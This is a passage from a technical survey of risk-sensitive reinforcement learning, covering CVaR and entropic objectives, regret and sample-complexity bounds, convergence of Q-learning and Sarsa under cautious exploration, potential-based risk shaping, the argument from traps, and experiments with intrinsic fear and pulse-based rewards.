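$$Z(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, Z(s',a'), \qquad a' = \arg\max_{a''} \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[Z(s',a'')\big]$$

Lim and Malik prove with two counterexamples that this rule does not, in general, optimise either version of CVaR. The first is the gamble above. After a failed first chance, the rule compares the CVaR of the remaining returns and picks the sure 0.01, so it misses the best policy for the whole return. In the second, the agent chooses at the start between the full two-chance gamble and the sure 0.01. The learned distribution of the gamble has a CVaR of 0.6, so the rule takes the gamble, although the sure payment is better under the nested objective. Both failures occur even with perfectly learned distributions, and in both cases a policy that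 depends only on the current state would have been optimal.

A designer who wants to keep risk out of the learned values can instead choose $a'$ by its mean and apply CVaR only when the robot acts. The learned distributions then describe the risk-neutral policy, which the robot doesn't follow, so the CVaR calculated from them can be wrong for the policy it does follow.

Lim and Malik correct their rule with a running threshold, much like Bäuerle and Ott's budget. The threshold starts at the α-quantile of the return. The agent subtracts each reward as it arrives, rescales for discounting, and picks the action with the smallest expected shortfall below the threshold. Lim and Malik show that the right distributions are a fixed point of the corrected update under certain conditions, but leave open whether learning always reaches it. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?*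 (2023) criticises this gap and notes that the correction works only for CVaR. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) points out that the method covers only problems where some optimal policy does not depend on the reward so far.

### Discounting and risk

Discounting makes an entropic objective less sensitive to risk in later payoffs. Multiplying a return by γ and scoring it at β gives the same result as scoring the original return at γβ and multiplying the score by γ. A payoff $t$ steps away therefore has an effective risk parameter of $\gamma^t\beta$. In the two-route example with β = 0.02 and γ = 0.9, if the payoff arrives six steps into the episode, the effective parameter is 0.0106 and the robot should take the long route. At seven steps it is 0.0096 and the robot should take the short route, although nothing about either route has changed. CVaR doesn't have this problem, because multiplying the return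 by γ multiplies the score by γ.

Moghimi and colleagues calculate how risk aversion and discounting interact. On an 8 × 8 grid, an agent commits to one of six targets at different distances, most of them with uncertain rewards. Under exponential discounting with γ = 0.8, a risk-neutral agent should choose a target with an even chance of 70 or 0. A risk-averse agent should choose an even chance of 40 or 10 if β = 0.5, and a sure 20 if β = 1.5. Under hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward $t$ steps away the weight $1/(1+t)$, the risk-neutral agent switches to a nearer target and the two risk-averse agents switch to more distant ones. The six combinations of risk attitude and discounting therefore lead to six different plans.

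They also prove that, for smooth objectives such as entropic risk, an agent with an infinite horizon becomes nearly risk-neutral about the distant future. It can follow its risk-averse preferences up to some planning horizon and then switch to a risk-neutral policy with little loss. Two agents with the same β but different discount factors γ can therefore differ in caution, so an experiment on risk-aware objectives has to keep γ fixed to isolate the effect of β.

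### The price in samples

Estimating a risk-averse score can take far more data than estimating a mean. On the short route, the robot falls on 5% of trips. Those falls contribute 15% of the average of $e^{-\beta R}$ at β = 0.02 and more than 95% at β = 0.1. At the higher value, the estimate therefore depends almost entirely on how many falls happen to be in the data.

Theorists measure the cost by regret, the total gap over all training episodes between the score of the best policy and the score of the policy the agent used. Fei, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first regret bounds for entropic risk. With $S$ states, $A$ actions, $H$ steps per episode, rewards between 0 and 1 and $T$ steps in total, the regret of one of their algorithms is at most of order

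$$\frac{e^{3|\beta|H^2}-1}{|\beta|H^2}\,\sqrt{H^3S^2A\,T}$$

up to logarithmic factors. They also gave a lower bound for any algorithm, with a factor of $(e^{|\beta|H/2}-1)/|\beta|$. The mean return has no such exponential cost, and as β goes to zero their upper bound reduces to a standard one.

Much of the gap between the two bounds came from the algorithm and its analysis. In *Exponential Bellman Equation and Improved Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Fei, Yang and colleagues (2021) removed the $H^2$ from the exponent, leaving a factor of $(e^{|\beta|H}-1)/(|\beta|H)$. At β = 0.1, this factor is 1.7 for episodes of ten steps and about 2,200 for episodes of a hundred. Liang and Luo found errors in the proof of the lower bound and proved a corrected bound with a smaller exponent, $\beta H/6$, but only for risk-seeking agents.

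These algorithms explore with a bonus for rarely tried actions, similar to Haupt and Narayanan's. The bonus in the 2020 algorithms has to grow with $|\beta|$, because a more risk-averse agent needs better estimates of rare bad outcomes. A more cautious objective can therefore require bolder exploration, whereas applying the objective's risk penalty to exploration as well would make exploration more cautious.

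More recent results suggest that exploration isn't the main source of the cost. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a learner with a simulator that can sample any action in any state, so it never has to find its way to rare situations. The objective applies entropic risk afresh at each step of a discounted task. To get within ε of the optimum, the learner still needs a number of samples that grows at least as

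$$\frac{SA}{\varepsilon^2\beta^2}\,e^{|\beta|/(1-\gamma)}$$

according to a lower bound by Mortensen and Talebi, and the paper's own method has the same exponential dependence. At γ = 0.99 and β = 0.1 the exponential is about 22,000.

Such lower bounds describe the worst case, and many tasks are easier. *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification* (2026) replaces the horizon in the exponent with the largest total reward the agent can achieve, which may be much smaller. Returns on the short route span 60 points, so at β = 0.02 the exponential is $e^{1.2}$, or about 3.3.

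CVaR of the whole return avoids the exponential, because no outcome can get more than 1/α times its ordinary weight. Bastani and colleagues prove a regret bound that is polynomial in the length of the episode and proportional to 1/α, so looking at the worst 1% instead of the worst 10% multiplies the bound by ten. They assume the agent can already compute the best CVaR policy for any model it has estimated. With nested measures, the bound can be exponential again. Ruszczyński and Zhang study one that draws $N$ possible next states and gives extra weight to the worst. Their regret bound has a factor of $N^{H-1}$, which is already 512 for two draws and ten steps.

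The need for more data also applies to learning from a fixed dataset, as in the four-way test protocol. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) proves that the amount of data needed can grow exponentially with $1/(1-\gamma)$. A dataset large enough to train the risk-neutral policy may therefore be far too small for the risk-averse one.

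## Theory of risk-guided exploration

A risk-aware objective changes the final policy no matter how much data the learner collects. If risk only guides the choice of training actions, however, enough data can remove its influence. This has been proved for tasks small enough to store every value in a table, but some risk rules violate the proof's conditions.

### When Q-learning ignores the behaviour policy

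Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the learned values converge to those of the optimal policy with probability 1. Their proof has four conditions:

- Rewards are bounded, and either γ is below 1 or every episode eventually ends.
- The learner stores a separate value for each action in each state.
- For each of these values, the step sizes add up to infinity but their squares do not.
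- The learner tries every action in every state infinitely often.

The behaviour policy matters only for the last two. Once the robot has taken an action, the reward and next state depend only on the environment, and the learning target uses the best next action rather than the one the robot takes. In Watkins and Dayan's proof, each step of experience is written on a card. The learned values after $n$ steps are exactly the optimal values of a game that replays cards from the first $n$. As the number of cards grows, the probabilities in this game approach those of the real environment. The behaviour policy affects how many cards there are for each action, but not the probabilities of the outcomes written on them.

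Watkins and Dayan say that no method could guarantee an optimal policy without infinitely many tries, though they concede that this may seem a strong condition. Boltzmann choice with a risk penalty satisfies it, because with bounded values and a fixed temperature the probability of every action stays above some positive minimum. The theorem sets no limit on how long convergence takes, so it covers even the low-temperature robot that never tried the short route in practice.

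A rule that makes dangerous actions ever rarer may or may not keep trying them infinitely often. *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) shows that an action gets infinitely many tries if its probabilities over successive visits to the state add up to infinity. If the probability is $1/i$ on the $i$-th visit, the robot tries the action about 14 times in the first million visits, and the count keeps growing. With a probability of $1/i^2$, the expected number of tries is only 1.6, even if the robot runs forever. The step sizes also matter. If an action's probability and its step size both shrink as $1/t$, where $t$ is the total number of steps so far, the step sizes it receives add up to a finite number, and its estimated value can settle at the wrong number.

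A rule that forbids actions fails the condition, and it can produce a harmful policy as well as a missed opportunity. Suppose every value in the cliff task starts at 0 and a rule forbids any step onto a cliff square. The robot never falls during training. Every action it has tried has a negative value, because each step gives a reward of −1, but the value of stepping from the start onto the first cliff square is still 0. When the designer removes the rule, the greedy policy steps off the cliff, returns to the start and does the same again. The zeros also affect the values of other actions, because Q-learning takes the maximum over all next actions, including forbidden ones. A step onto a square directly above the cliff therefore gets a value of −1, the same as a step into the goal.

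The obvious fix is to leave forbidden actions out of the maximum. Watkins and Dayan note that their theorem extends to tasks where the available actions differ from state to state, so Q-learning then converges to the best policy that obeys the ban. In the cliff task, this policy still takes the 13-step route, so the ban does not reduce the return. In the two-route example, banning the short route lowers the final policy's mean return from 7 to 6, although no reward includes a penalty. A permanent ban is therefore a constraint on the objective, even if the designer thinks of it as a rule for exploration. A temporary ban does not change what Q-learning converges to, because the learner still has infinitely many tries after it ends.

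### What Sarsa needs in addition

Singh and colleagues prove that Sarsa converges to the optimal values if its behaviour policy tries every action in every state infinitely often and becomes greedy in the limit. The second condition is needed because Sarsa learns the value of the policy it follows, including its exploratory actions. For example, exploring with probability $c/n$ on the $n$-th visit to a state, with $c$ between 0 and 1, satisfies both conditions.

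If exploration never fades, Sarsa can still converge, but to a different optimum. Singh and colleagues consider behaviour policies, such as ε-greedy, that choose each action with a fixed probability set by its value rank. Sarsa then finds the best policy among those that must keep exploring at these rates. In their three-state example with γ = 0.9, the better action in one state leads towards a place where a wrong move loses a lot of reward. Without exploration, this action is worth 75.8 and the alternative 74.9. When half of all actions are exploratory, the order reverses, with values of 58.6 and 58.8.

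With a risk rule, the behaviour must also become greedy with respect to $Q$ itself. Removing the random moves is not enough if the robot still chooses by the penalised values $Q - wF$. In the courier example, a robot that always followed the penalised ranking would take the long route from the junction. Sarsa would learn a value of 6 for the junction, so the robot would hand over the parcel for 6.5, although the best policy from the junction is worth 7. The weight $w$ must therefore fade as well, or at least fall below 20, where the penalty reverses the ranking of the two routes.

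Neither theorem covers neural networks. Watkins had already shown that Q-learning may not converge when its values are not stored in a table, and Ostrovski and colleagues found that Atari networks performed poorly when trained on data from games played by another network.

### A risk penalty that cancels out

Some risk penalties can go into the reward without changing the optimal policy. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward of every step from $s$ to $s'$. Over $n$ steps, the discounted sum of these terms is

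$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of each intermediate state is added to the return when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves, with the same discount both times, so the two terms cancel. If the potential is 0 wherever an episode ends, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which no action can change. The same holds from any later state $s$, so the optimal value of every action in $s$ shifts by $-\Phi(s)$ and the best action does not change.

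To turn this into a risk penalty, let $D(s)$ be the danger of a state and set $\Phi(s) = -w\,D(s)$. The extra reward is then $w\,[D(s) - \gamma D(s')]$, which penalizes the agent for entering a dangerous state and cancels the penalty when it leaves. In the cliff task, let $D$ be 1 on the ten squares directly above the drop and 0 elsewhere, with $w = 10$. The robot loses 10 when it reaches the first of these squares, gets no extra reward as it moves along them, and gains 10 when it leaves the last one, so the edge route still returns −13. An ordinary penalty of 10 for each dangerous square would lower that return to −113, and the robot would take the route one row higher, which returns −15.

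A crash that ends the episode also cancels the earlier danger penalties, because the potential there has to be 0. Designers can easily get this wrong, since a risk function would naturally give a crash the highest danger. If $D = 1$ in the crash state, the sum keeps an extra term of $-\gamma^n w$, which penalizes crashing and can change the optimal policy.

Ng and colleagues also prove a converse result: any extra reward that depends on the state, action and next state but doesn't have this form changes the optimal policy in some environment. The penalty that Lipton and colleagues subtract from the learning target doesn't have this form, so it isn't guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged.

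In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization Are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) showed that the potential does nothing that different starting values couldn't do. Take one learner with the extra reward and another without it, but add $\Phi(s)$ to the second learner's starting values. Write $\tilde Q$ for the first learner's values and $Q$ for the second's, so that $Q = \tilde Q + \Phi$ at the start. If both learn from the same step, the first learner's error is

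$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\max_{a'}\tilde Q(s',a') - \tilde Q(s,a) = r + \gamma\max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

The right-hand side is the second learner's error, so both values change by the same amount and still differ by $\Phi(s)$. Greedy, ε-greedy and Boltzmann rules depend only on the differences between action values in a state, so the two learners also choose actions with the same probabilities.

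A risk penalty of this form is therefore equivalent to low initial values for dangerous states. It is part of the reward but affects only learning, and its effect gradually fades with experience. With a step size of 0.1, an initial value keeps about a tenth of its weight after 22 updates. An initial value can still do lasting harm if it is so low that the robot stops visiting those states.

### The argument from traps

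An agent can try every action in every state infinitely often only if it can recover from every mistake. Singh and colleagues assume that every state can be reached from every other. In a simulator, the agent can restart after each crash, but a robot that breaks beyond repair cannot continue exploring.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study agents that get no restarts and may face any environment a computer could simulate. They call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, its expected future reward approaches the best achievable from its current position. This standard is modest in that an agent that has fallen into a trap can still meet it by doing as well as is possible inside the trap.

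They also assume that the true environment offers no way to get nearly maximal reward forever. Under this assumption, they prove that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or reach a point after which it has no recognisable opportunity to be destroyed. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent in the real world that cannot even damage itself has lost most of its abilities.

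The proof first shows that the agent has to try everything. Suppose it tries some plan, such as jumping off a ledge, only five times, although the opportunity keeps coming up. Another environment could behave identically except that the sixth jump brings maximal reward forever. Because the agent never makes that jump, its experience is the same in both environments, and in the second it permanently misses the best option. This contradicts the claim that it becomes optimal in every environment. The agent therefore has to repeat the plan forever, and if each attempt has at least some fixed chance of destroying it, its eventual destruction is certain. On the short route, with a 5% risk per trip and no repairs, the chance of surviving 100 trips is 0.6%.

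The argument works only because the guarantee covers every computable environment, including absurd ones. One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, so his behavior was not asymptotically optimal. The conclusion does not apply if a designer can rule out such environments in advance, for example because engineers already know how falls affect robots. Otherwise, the designer must choose between a risk rule that permanently keeps the agent away from traps and a guarantee of eventual optimality.

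Cohen and colleagues replace the guarantee of asymptotic optimality with a weaker one. Their agent, Mentee, leaves all exploration to a mentor. It hands over control more often when it expects to learn a lot from doing so. When it keeps control, it takes the action that looks best under its current beliefs. In the limit, it does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability of handing over control goes to zero. Its safety depends on the mentor avoiding traps. In a simple simulated environment with unrecoverable mistakes and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents.

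### When safe exploration costs little

Safe exploration takes far fewer samples if the agent can restart after each episode and the designer tolerates a small rate of accidents. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) studies an agent that explores without any reward and must afterwards find a near-optimal policy for whatever reward it receives. During exploration, the expected cost of each episode must stay below a limit $d$. The agent knows the cost of each action in each state, but not which states the actions lead to. It starts with a baseline policy whose expected cost is below the limit by a known margin $\kappa$.

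The agent builds a model of the environment and calculates a bound on the model's error for each policy. It treats a policy as safe if the estimated cost plus the error bound is below the limit. It runs the safe policy with the largest error bound because it can learn the most from that policy. The agent runs only the baseline policy until the model is accurate enough for that policy.

Even if a dangerous policy is never permitted by itself, the agent may be able to follow it in a few episodes and the baseline in the rest. The expected cost of this mixture rises in proportion to the share of dangerous episodes, and Huang and colleagues construct the error bound so that it rises at least as fast as the cost at first. Small errors on the permitted mixtures therefore imply limited errors on policies that the agent could not have run in every episode.

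For $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode, their method needs on the order of $HS^2A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes without a safety limit, where ε is the permitted loss of return. With a limit on exploration only, the number is at most of order

$$\frac{HS^2A}{\Delta^2}\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{1}{\kappa^2}\right)$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here $\Delta$ is the gap between the limit and the lowest cost that any policy can achieve. The title's "nearly no additional" samples is fair if the gap is large, but a tight limit makes $1/\Delta^2$ very large.

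With the earlier cap of 0.02 falls per trip in the two-route example, $\Delta$ is 0.02 and the factor $1/\Delta^2$ is 2,500. The robot actually needs only 2.5 times as many trips to collect the same data about the short route, because the cap still allows that route on 40% of trips. The number of trips needed is finite for any cap above zero, but it grows without bound as the cap approaches zero. At zero, the robot can never try the short route, so no number of trips is enough.

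This result is also consistent with the argument from traps, because the limit applies to expected cost. Huang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent never violates that limit during exploration, but a robot that uses its full allowance still falls about 20 times in 1,000 trips. If each fall destroyed it, the robot would last about 50 trips on average.

### Cautious objectives with bold exploration

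An agent can learn a cautious final policy without exploring cautiously. In *Risk-Sensitive Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, Ni, Liu and Lai (2024) also let an agent explore before it knows the reward, but the final objective is CVaR at some level α. During exploration, the agent always takes the action with the largest bound on its remaining error. This bound depends on the state, the action and the data so far, but not on the reward or α.

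The level of risk aversion affects only when the agent stops exploring and how it calculates the final policy. The agent stops once the error bound at the start of the episode is below $\varepsilon\alpha/3$, so a more risk-averse objective makes it explore for longer but no more cautiously. Ni and colleagues show that the agent needs at most on the order of $S^2AH^4/(\varepsilon^2\alpha^2)$ episodes, up to logarithmic factors, and that any method needs at least on the order of $S^2AH^2/(\varepsilon^2\alpha)$. Moving from the worst tenth of returns ($\alpha = 0.1$) to the worst hundredth ($\alpha = 0.01$) therefore multiplies the upper bound by 100 and the lower bound by 10. Data collected for the worst hundredth also suffice for the worst tenth, so one exploration phase can serve a range of objectives.

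*Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* (Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues, 2019) uses optimistic exploration to learn a policy whose objective is CVaR. The agent learns the distribution of returns, but at each update it moves some probability from the lower tail to the upper tail. Uncertain actions then look better than the data support, so the agent tries them.

### The Bayesian objection

A Bayesian can object that separating exploration from the objective, as everything so far has done, is artificial. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, which gives a probability for each environment it might be in, and maximises its expected return over its whole life. What it learns from an action improves its later decisions, and the expected return already includes this improvement. The agent therefore tries an uncertain action exactly when the information is worth the danger, without needing an ε, a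 bonus or a risk rule.

Suppose the robot doesn't know whether the short route has a 5% or a 20% chance of a fall, and considers them equally likely. The route is worth 7 in the first case and −2 in the second, or 2.5 on average, against a sure 6 for the long route. The first short trip therefore lowers expected return by 3.5. Even if that trip revealed the true risk, the robot would gain only 1 per later trip if the risk was 5%, and nothing if it was 20%. How cautious the robot should be therefore depends on how many trips remain. With eight or fewer, exploring cannot raise the total expected return, but with thousands it can, although a single trip reveals much less than the true risk.

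The argument from traps also doesn't apply to a Bayes-optimal agent, because such an agent may stop exploring for good. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. The uncertain one gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent starts with a probability of 1/2 that the reward always stays at 0. The discount factor is 0.9, and values are normalised so that a steady reward of 1 has a value of 1. At the start, trying the uncertain action once has an expected value of 0.5875, against 0.5 for staying with the safe one. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that the reward always stays at 0 rises to 102/103. Another try then has an expected value of at most about 0.46, so the agent never tries it again. If the reward changes to 1 at step 200, the agent gets half the reward it could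 have from then on. Given their theorem, Cohen and colleagues consider this kind of behaviour reasonable.

The objection is correct in principle. For an ideal Bayesian agent, a separate risk rule would either repeat what the expected return already includes or distort it. A designer who wants the agent to be more cautious has to change its rewards, prior or objective. But few designers can build such an agent, because it has to plan over everything it might come to believe as well as every state it might reach. Researchers think this is intractable for all but small problems, so real agents need simpler ways to deal with ignorance.

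### Attitudes to ignorance that fade

One such approach puts the agent's attitude to epistemic uncertainty into its value estimates and lets that attitude disappear as data accumulate. O'Donoghue, in *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds*, uses an exponential utility to make an agent seek out uncertainty. The formula resembles entropic risk with the sign reversed, but the average is over the agent's beliefs about the optimal value $Q^*$ of an action, instead of over chance in the environment:

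$$T\,\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{Q^*(s,a)/T}\big]$$

If the belief about a one-step choice is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, this equals $\mu + \sigma^2/(2T)$. Suppose that after a few trips the robot estimates the short route at 5, with a standard deviation of 2. At $T = 1$ the score is 7, so the robot prefers the short route to a sure 6. A cautious version would subtract the same term and get 3. Once the standard deviation has dropped to 0.2, each version's score differs from the mean by only 0.02.

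In tasks with several steps, O'Donoghue's K-learning calculates an upper bound on this score with a modified Bellman equation. The equation adds a bonus that shrinks as the agent tries the action more often, and it replaces the maximum over next actions with a smooth version controlled by $T$. The agent then applies Boltzmann choice to the resulting K-values. As $T$ falls to zero and the number of tries grows, the K-values approach the ordinary optimal values. After $N$ steps, the regret averaged over the prior is at most of order $\sqrt{H^3SAN}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is within a factor of $\sqrt{H}$ of the best possible.

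O'Donoghue tested K-learning on DeepSea, a square grid where the agent moves down one row per step and must go right every time to reach the only reward with a positive average. ε-greedy Q-learning did not solve grids larger than 6 × 6 within 100,000 episodes. Q-learning with Boltzmann action selection but no bonus failed on grids larger than 14 × 14. On a 50 × 50 grid, K-learning first found the reward shortly after episode 300 and was collecting it consistently by episode 1,000.

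Song, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs*, allow the attitude to go either way. Their agent keeps a probability distribution over the unknown transition probabilities $P$, and evaluates an action by a quantile of its expected value under that distribution:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\;\mathrm{quantile}_q\Big[\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big]$$

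A level $q$ below 0.5 penalises ignorance and a level above 0.5 rewards it. Song and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy, the average shift in value shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of steps observed. With the payoffs of the two-route example, $q = 0.1$ lowers the short route's value by about 1.7 after 100 short trips and by 0.5 after 1,000. The robot switches from the long to the short route once it has data on about 280 short trips. If it instead maximised the CVaR of the return at α = 0.1, it would never switch, because CVaR penalises chance as well as ignorance.

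But a robot that prefers the long route doesn't make 280 short trips. The proof assumes that the data come from the policy under evaluation and that each state receives a lasting share of them, so it guarantees nothing about actions that caution keeps the agent from trying. Song and colleagues' experiments show this problem in RiverSwim, a chain of states with a small reward near the start and a large one at the far end. Agents with $q$ fixed at 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 all stayed near the start of a ten-state chain, and their regret kept growing almost linearly.

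To avoid this, Song and colleagues raise $q$ over time. The interaction is divided into stretches of random length, and in stretch $k$ the level for each action is

$$q_k(s,a) = \max\Big\{1-\delta\,n_k(s,a)\,\frac{\ln(2k)}{\sqrt{k}},\;q_{\min}\Big\}$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of times that action has been tried divided by the average over all actions, and δ sets how strongly the level responds. With δ = 1, an action with an average number of tries has a level of 0.47 in stretch 100 and 0.90 in stretch 10,000. An action with a tenth of the average number of tries already has a level of 0.95 in stretch 100. The agent is cautious about most actions early on and later becomes optimistic, starting with the actions it has tried least. Regret relative to the true optimum grows at most as the square root of the number of steps, up to logarithmic factors, and the bound includes a term proportional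 to δ for the regret added by early caution.

In RiverSwim, this schedule did better than fixed levels and had lower regret than posterior sampling, which picks one plausible model at random and acts as if it were true. In a version of the FrozenLake grid, a shortcut led to a hole with probability 0.7 or 0.9, and an agent in the hole escaped with probability 0.2 per step. All the quantile agents had lower regret than posterior sampling there, because they were less easily misled by a few optimistic guesses about the shortcut. More caution wasn't always better, since a fixed level of 0.1 sometimes had higher regret than 0.3.

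K-learning starts with optimism and the quantile schedule with caution, but both are designed to find the policy that maximises ordinary expected return. Song and colleagues distinguish their work from safe exploration because the risk they consider comes from limited data, not from the environment. Once a robot has learned precisely that the short route carries a 5% chance of a fall, the penalty for uncertainty no longer applies and the robot takes that route.

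## Experiments that put a learned risk function in the learning target

Once the robot has learned the low value of stepping off a cliff, a table of values keeps it, but a neural network can lose it. A deep Q-network (DQN) trains on a buffer of stored experience, which contains fewer and fewer crashes once the agent has learned to avoid them. Further training can then push the values of dangerous actions back up until the agent crashes again. Lipton and colleagues designed their method, intrinsic fear, to break this cycle. They argue that a larger penalty for crashing would not break it, because the penalty disappears from the buffer along with the crashes.

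### How intrinsic fear works

The designer only has to recognise a catastrophe, such as a lost life in a game, after it has happened. The method stores states in two extra buffers. When an episode ends in a catastrophe, its last $k$ states go into a danger buffer and all its earlier states go into a safe buffer, where $k$ is called the fear radius. With a radius of 5 and a crash at step 100, the danger buffer gets 5 states and the safe buffer gets 95. Catastrophes are rare enough that the danger buffer can keep all of its states.

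A separate network, the fear model, learns to classify states as dangerous or safe. Half of each training batch comes from the danger buffer, labeled 1, and half from the safe buffer, labeled 0. Lipton and colleagues treat the model's output $F(s)$ as the probability of a catastrophe within $k$ steps, but sampling equally from the two buffers inflates this estimate. If only one stored state in a hundred is a danger state, a perfectly trained model gives a score of 0.5 to a state whose true chance of a catastrophe is 1%.

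The learner subtracts this score from its target:

$$y = r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \lambda F(s')$$

If $s'$ is a catastrophe, the target is $r - \lambda$. The weight λ grows from zero to its full value over a set number of steps, because applying large penalties from the start made training less stable.

The agent also acts on the penalised values and is compared with an ordinary DQN, so the experiments cover only the "both" and "neither" cells of the four-way design.

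### A bound on the lost return

Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward an agent can lose because of the penalty. Let $p$ be the share of steps that the best ordinary policy spends in danger zones, the states fewer than $k$ steps from a catastrophe. The best policy under the penalised reward then earns at most $\lambda p$ less per step, on average, than the best ordinary policy.

In the penalised task, the best ordinary policy loses at most λ for each step in a danger zone and nothing elsewhere, so its average score drops by at most $\lambda p$. The best penalised policy scores at least as well in that task, and its ordinary return is at least as high as its penalised score because the penalty only subtracts. Its ordinary return is therefore at most $\lambda p$ per step below that of the best ordinary policy. With λ = 0.5 and $p$ = 2%, the loss is at most 0.01 per step, on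 a scale where rewards run from 0 to 1.

The bound is useful only if the best policy rarely goes near danger, and the designer has to know this in advance. The cliff grid does not meet this condition. It has only four rows, so with a fear radius of 5 every square is in a danger zone, $p$ is 1, and the bound allows a loss of λ on every step. If only the ten squares directly above the drop count as dangerous and λ is 1, the edge route scores −23. The robot then takes the route one row higher and loses 2 points per trip, while the bound allows a loss of 10.

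Many real tasks reward getting close to danger. Lipton and colleagues mention a robot barber that gets better feedback for a closer shave, but shaving even slightly closer than is safe would be catastrophic. The best policy for such a robot works right next to the danger zone, or inside it.

The theorem also compares two optimal policies, and a trained network may not reach either one. A further result is that the average loss caused by errors in the fear model shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of training samples, if those samples come from the states the resulting policy visits. But an agent that has learned to avoid danger visits different states from the agent that supplied the samples, and an appendix adds a term for this shift.

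### Two toy problems and three Atari games

In Adventure Seeker, a player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1. Each move goes left or right by 0.01, plus noise of about the same size, and the reward is the player's height. A player who moves past position 1 falls and dies. The simple solution is to move right below some threshold and left above it. The DQN soon found a good policy, but with further training it collapsed into always moving right and kept dying. With a fear radius of 5 and a weight of 40, every intrinsic-fear agent stopped dying within 14 runs. The bound does little to explain this success, because rewards never exceed 1 here, and at a weight of 40 the bound guarantees nothing once the best policy spends 2.5% of its time in danger.

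In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the results depended heavily on the fear radius. With a short radius, some agents survived for millions of steps and others kept failing. In the failed runs, the fear model predicted danger only in the last five moves before a catastrophe, when it was too late to correct course. In the better runs, it often gave scores between 0.1 and 0.5 earlier on. When Lipton and colleagues widened the radius to 20, the fear agents far outperformed the DQN. Training an ordinary DQN more often on catastrophic states did not help. Training more on catastrophes was apparently not enough without a penalty on the states leading up to them.

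The Atari experiments used a radius of 5 and a weight of 0.5, and the results varied by game. In Asteroids, the fear agent had higher reward and fewer catastrophes. In Freeway, where a chicken earns points only by crossing a busy road, the DQN never scored within the time limit, but the fear agent learned to cross. A penalty for getting hit gives the learner feedback long before its first point, so the gain in Freeway probably comes more from faster learning than from caution.

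In Seaquest, the fear agent earned much more reward than the DQN but had about the same rate of catastrophes. Lipton and colleagues suggest that it may have found policies that trade lives for points. The experiment can't confirm this, because the penalty may have changed the data, the values or both. The result still shows that a danger penalty can increase an agent's reward without reducing its rate of catastrophes.

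### A reward trained on drivers' pulses

With intrinsic fear, an agent must experience catastrophes to learn from them. *Visceral Machines* (McDuff and Kapoor, 2018) instead based its risk signal on people's pulse. Four licensed drivers each spent about 20 minutes steering a simulated car through a maze while a sensor on one finger recorded their pulse. Under stress, the body diverts blood from the extremities, and the pulse wave in the finger shrinks. A network learned to predict the size of this wave from the driver's view, on a scale from 0 for the strongest stress response to 1 for the calmest. Its output was low near walls and in tight turns, often before any collision.

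The car then learned from a mixture of two rewards:

$$\hat r = m\,r + (1-m)\,\tilde r$$

Here $r$ is the task reward, $\tilde r$ is the predicted pulse and $m$ is the share of the task reward. The tasks were to drive fast, to get far from the start and to reach a goal. A collision gave a task reward of −10 and ended the episode. McDuff and Kapoor averaged 10 training runs for each value of $m$ and plotted only the task reward, so that different values of $m$ could be compared fairly.

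Intermediate values of $m$, around 0.25, worked best, although the exact value depended on the task. At 0.25, three quarters of the weight is on the pulse, yet the car learned the task faster than with the task reward alone. When the pulse dominated completely, the car avoided collisions but barely moved. A calm view earns close to 1 on every step, so the car can collect reward indefinitely by creeping around in open space.

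The same feature makes the good results harder to interpret, because any positive reward per step encourages a car to survive, whether or not the reward carries information about danger. McDuff and Kapoor partly addressed this in one control, which replaced the pulse network with a formula based on the distance to the nearest wall. The formula also gives a positive reward on every step. In the speed task, the pulse network gave higher task reward and longer episodes than the formula, so a bonus for surviving can't be the whole explanation.

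In the four-way design, $m = 1$ falls in the "neither" cell, and every lower value of $m$ falls in the "both" cell. The car chooses its actions from values trained on the mixed reward.

### A risk weight that decays

McDuff and Kapoor also tested a version in which the pulse fades out. In episode $N$, the share of the task reward is

$$m = 1 - \frac{1}{N}$$

The car starts with the pulse alone, and the pulse's weight falls to 10% by episode 10 and about 1% by episode 95. In the speed task, episodes were longer with this schedule than with $m$ fixed at 0.25.

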